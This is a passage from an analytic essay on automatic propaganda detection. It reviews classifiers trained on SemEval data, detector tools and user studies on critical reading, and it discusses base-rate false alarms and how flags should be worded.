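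A blind review could separate these cases. Researchers would mix the passages that only the model marked with those that only the original annotators marked, hide the source of each mark, and ask new annotators to apply the written definition. If the new annotators rejected most of the model's marks, the model's labels would be wrong, and if they accepted most of them, the gold labels would be incomplete. If they disagreed with each other, the definition would need clarifying.

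### Grading propaganda written by machines

Jose and colleagues tested detectors on text written by language models. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write articles from short thesis statements, once as propaganda and once as neutral news. One classifier labeled each article as propaganda or not, and six others, trained on the PTC, checked each sentence for propaganda techniques. The first classifier flagged 99% of the propaganda articles by GPT-4o and Mistral and 77% of Llama's. Among the neutral articles, it flagged none of GPT-4o's, 14% of Llama's and 25% of Mistral's.

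According to the technique classifiers, GPT-4o used flag-waving about three times as often as human propagandists and appeals to fear about four times as often. All three models used more loaded language and exaggeration than the human writers. Jose and colleagues suggest that this reliance on emotion may help explain why machine-written propaganda persuades people. However, they had prompted the models to "adopt a passionate and urgent tone" and make bold claims, so the counts partly reflect the prompt. They had also prompted the models to present facts selectively, but the classifiers could not measure this because the PTC has no label for it (card stacking).

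The classifiers also picked up other patterns from their training data. The one for flag-waving marked a sentence about praying for "our state" after an earthquake, and the one for doubt mostly marked questions. The one for loaded language marked a description of sugar prices "languishing" at a low level. Three human experts checked 200 of Llama's articles, and their counts agreed well with the classifier's only for loaded language. Agreement on doubt was so poor that the researchers dropped that technique from the analysis.

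The classifier for whole articles agreed almost perfectly with the experts, but this was an easy test because the prompts had asked for opposite styles. Its training data is a greater worry, because the classifier could have reached much of its F1 of 0.98 by learning to tell two collections apart. Of the 485 propaganda articles in that data, 350 came from the PTC, while 346 of the 359 non-propaganda articles came from the Proppy collection.

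Jose and colleagues then trained Llama to prefer neutral articles to propagandistic ones. With the most effective method, the share of its articles flagged as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. Two experts read 50 of the new articles and found at most one that was propaganda, so the training evidently removed overt propaganda. The technique counts alone could not have shown this, because they would also fall if the model had learned to slant articles in calm language.

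*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines a real influence campaign that used a language model to rewrite press articles. It compares the campaign's texts with the mainstream press on vagueness, sentiment and sourcing. Missing sources are a kind of omission that a program can look for without knowing the facts, because the article shows whether it attributes its claims to anyone.

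## Showing technique labels to readers

Da San Martino and colleagues, who organised the SemEval-2020 task, hoped that automatic detection would eventually teach people to spot propaganda "by themselves". They also warn that a system may wrongly flag text as propaganda, and want it to display that warning to users.

### What the tools display

*Prta*, which the same research group released in 2020, collects articles from about 250 feeds, Twitter accounts and websites. It highlights the spans it detects, with a colour for each technique. Readers can hover over a span to see a short description of the technique, and use a slider to set the confidence threshold for highlighting. They can also paste in their own text.

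Prta gives each article a propaganda score, the share of its words inside highlighted spans. Because the score depends only on length, one appeal to authority of average length counts for slightly more than five average pieces of loaded language. Prta also charts the techniques by outlet. In coverage of gun control, it detected a lot of name calling and doubt at the BBC, and a preference for flag-waving and slogans at Fox News. Prta uses the group's best model from 2019, which made so many errors in finding and naming techniques that these differences could easily come from its mistakes.

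The Prta paper uses a Churchill speech from the beginning of the Second World War as its example of a text pasted into the program. The program marks flag-waving and appeals to fear, which the paper calls understandable in a speech meant to prepare the British for war. The paper also says that propagandist news can be true, harmless or even good, but it describes no feature that shows this caveat to people reading the coloured text.

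*Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) presents a newer tool with more worrying labels. A classifier trained on the PTC estimates the probability that a sentence is propaganda. The tool labels sentences below 0.50 "safe", those up to 0.75 "mild" and the rest "severe". These words describe degrees of harm, but the probability measures only the classifier's confidence that the sentence is propaganda. The tool could therefore label an obvious but trivial insult "severe" and would probably label a calmly worded lie "safe".

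The tool then sends the flagged sentences, typically five to eight in a 40-sentence article, to GPT-5.2, which names a technique and explains its choice. If GPT-5.2 finds no technique, the sentence stays highlighted and the explanation panel stays blank. Kimmeth and colleagues chose this design so that an ambiguous answer from GPT-5.2 would not suppress a warning. But the reader sees an unexplained warning and isn't told that the two models disagreed. The team has not yet run a user study.

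Other tools focus more on explanation. *Check News in One Click* (Solopova, Herman and colleagues, 2024) presents an application for detecting pro-Kremlin propaganda in seven languages, which points out manipulative wording and keywords. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that highlights fallacies, suggests searches and offers questions to think about or discuss. In a trial with 18 people, the extension made users more attentive, though some disliked it because it did not suit what they wanted from reading. Questions seem a sensible format for an unreliable detector, since an unnecessary question about a fair passage does less damage than wrongly labelling it.

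### A benefit that lasted one article

*Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2024) reported that people read news more critically while using ClarifAI, a tool that uses a language model to detect and explain propaganda. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested whether the benefit lasts after people stop using such a tool. The researchers recruited 506 native English speakers with no background in media or political studies, and 424 returned a week later. Their browser extension used GPT-4o to find the 14 SemEval-2020 techniques in an article and explain each one, and it could add background information from a web search.

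The last column of the table shows how much each group differed from the control group in critical thinking during the first part of the experiment. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

| What the group received | People | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 100 | – |
| A list of the 14 techniques with examples | 103 | Not significant |
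| The tool, with explanations | 102 | 0.33 |
| The tool, with background information | 101 | 0.28 |
| The tool, with both | 100 | 0.52 |

A difference of 0.52 means the average person in the last group scored higher than about 70% of the control group. The score comes from six questions about how reading felt, such as whether it was more like a quick skim or a slow, careful read. The score is a weak measure of critical thinking, because somebody can read slowly and still be misled, and a tool that adds notes to an article will slow most people down anyway.

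When the tool groups read a second article without help in the same session, their scores no longer differed significantly from those of the other groups. A week later, on a third article, only one of the ten comparisons between groups was significant, which could easily be due to chance.

The early gain is uncertain because people with the tool read a different article from people without it. That article may have required more attention, which would explain both the higher scores and the later drop. The result on the second article is more reliable because everyone read the same text, although the tool groups may have been tired by then.

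People who had used the tool felt more aware of propaganda techniques, but they were no better at recognising propagandistic statements. The experiment used the tool's own output to decide which statements were propagandistic, so these people had not learned to agree with the tool either. Hoferer and colleagues suggest that people relied on the tool as a "crutch", and propose repeated sessions in which it gradually marks less. Their experiment tested a single use by paid participants, so it does not show whether months of voluntary use would help.

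Training readers with marked text worked better in *Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In the first of its two experiments, 470 people rated 23 news sentences for bias and then another 23 without any marks. Those who had seen experts' labels on the first set did better on the second than those who had seen none, by a quarter of a standard deviation. With a program's labels, the advantage was similar in size but not statistically significant. In the second experiment, with 846 people, underlining biased phrases in two articles about an American court case helped readers find biased sentences in an unmarked article about a space telescope.

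Practice is one likely reason for the better result, since people in the first experiment judged sentence after sentence with the answers in view. The labels were for bias rather than propaganda techniques, and Spinde and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasted. Underlining phrases did not significantly help people choose the less biased of the two training articles, even while the underlining was visible, so noticing slanted phrases and judging a whole article seem to be separate skills.

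### Does it breed distrust?

A reader who learns to see techniques everywhere may stop believing accurate reports. Guo and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 749 American adults. Some read a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion strategies and practised on three claims. Some of these participants also read a reminder that using a strategy does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims from 1 to 7.

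The briefing with the reminder widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, though the increase was not statistically significant. The gap grew by 0.42 points on topics people called unfamiliar and by only 0.04 on familiar ones. This pattern is plausible, since somebody who already knows about an event needs fewer clues from the wording. But more people dropped out of the groups with the long briefings (15%, against 8% in the other groups), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

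The briefings did not make people noticeably more suspicious of true claims. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in every group, and the statistical test rules out a fall of more than 0.3 standard deviations. This held even without the reminder, although one of the language models in the parallel experiment responded more suspiciously without it.

The result is encouraging for teaching but less so for automatic flags, because participants read short claims that no program had marked and so never saw a false alarm. A tool that highlights fair sentences in an accurate article could still make people distrust the article. The strategies also differ from the SemEval labels, notably by including fabrication and cherry-picking, so the experiment did not test the effect of briefing people on the 14 techniques.

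### When most flags are wrong

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if propaganda is uncommon in what people read. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles are propaganda, and a detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Of the 230 articles it flags, 190 would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other articles | 190 | 760 | 950 |
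| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged articles, or 17%, are propaganda. A flag raises the probability that an article is propaganda from 5% to 17%, which gives readers a reason to look more closely but not enough evidence to conclude that it is propaganda.

Researchers often test detectors on collections in which about half the texts are propaganda. There, the same detector would flag 400 of 500 propagandistic articles and 100 of the 500 others, so 80% of its flags would be right. Quoting that 80% to newspaper readers would badly mislead them. To make even half the flags right in the original example, the detector's developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 20% to about 4%. If a detector also wrongly flagged one political side's articles more often, readers of that side's newspapers would see more false alarms than other readers.

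In the example, each flag reads "propaganda". If the same 230 flags read "loaded language" instead, all of them could be correct, because fair articles also contain emotional words.

### "Propaganda" or "loaded language"

Under the Institute's definition, to flag the words "stupid and petty" in the Manchin article as "propaganda" is to claim that somebody deliberately designed them to serve a predetermined end. Evidence for this would have to concern the author or publisher, such as instructions from a party or a long run of articles that ignored inconvenient facts. Ross's definition would also require evidence that the message was defective. The three words provide very little evidence of either.

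Flagging the words as "loaded language" is a much weaker claim. The main evidence is their strong emotional implications, which people of different politics could check by comparing the words with a plainer alternative. But the 2020 definition requires the writer to use such words "to influence an audience", so the label implies something modest about purpose. It may also attribute the insult to the wrong person if the writer is quoting somebody else. "Emotionally strong wording" would avoid both problems and leave readers to decide whether the wording is fair.

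A flag can also describe the source, as Twitter's "state-affiliated media" tags did. Such a tag is based on evidence about who owns or controls the outlet and makes no claim about a particular sentence. Even accurate tags may have little effect. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, an American experiment from 2022, found that the tags did not reduce belief in false claims from state media, apparently because people rarely noticed them.

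Tools can also present a passage that uses a technique as propaganda, which is a stronger claim. Hoferer and colleagues define the 14 techniques in their prompt, but then ask GPT-4o to explain why each passage "is considered political propaganda". Their example of an appeal to authority is a report that the World Health Organization called a new medicine the most effective treatment for a disease. The prompt leaves out the condition that the claim has no other support. A reader could therefore open an ordinary health story and find an explanation of why it is political propaganda.
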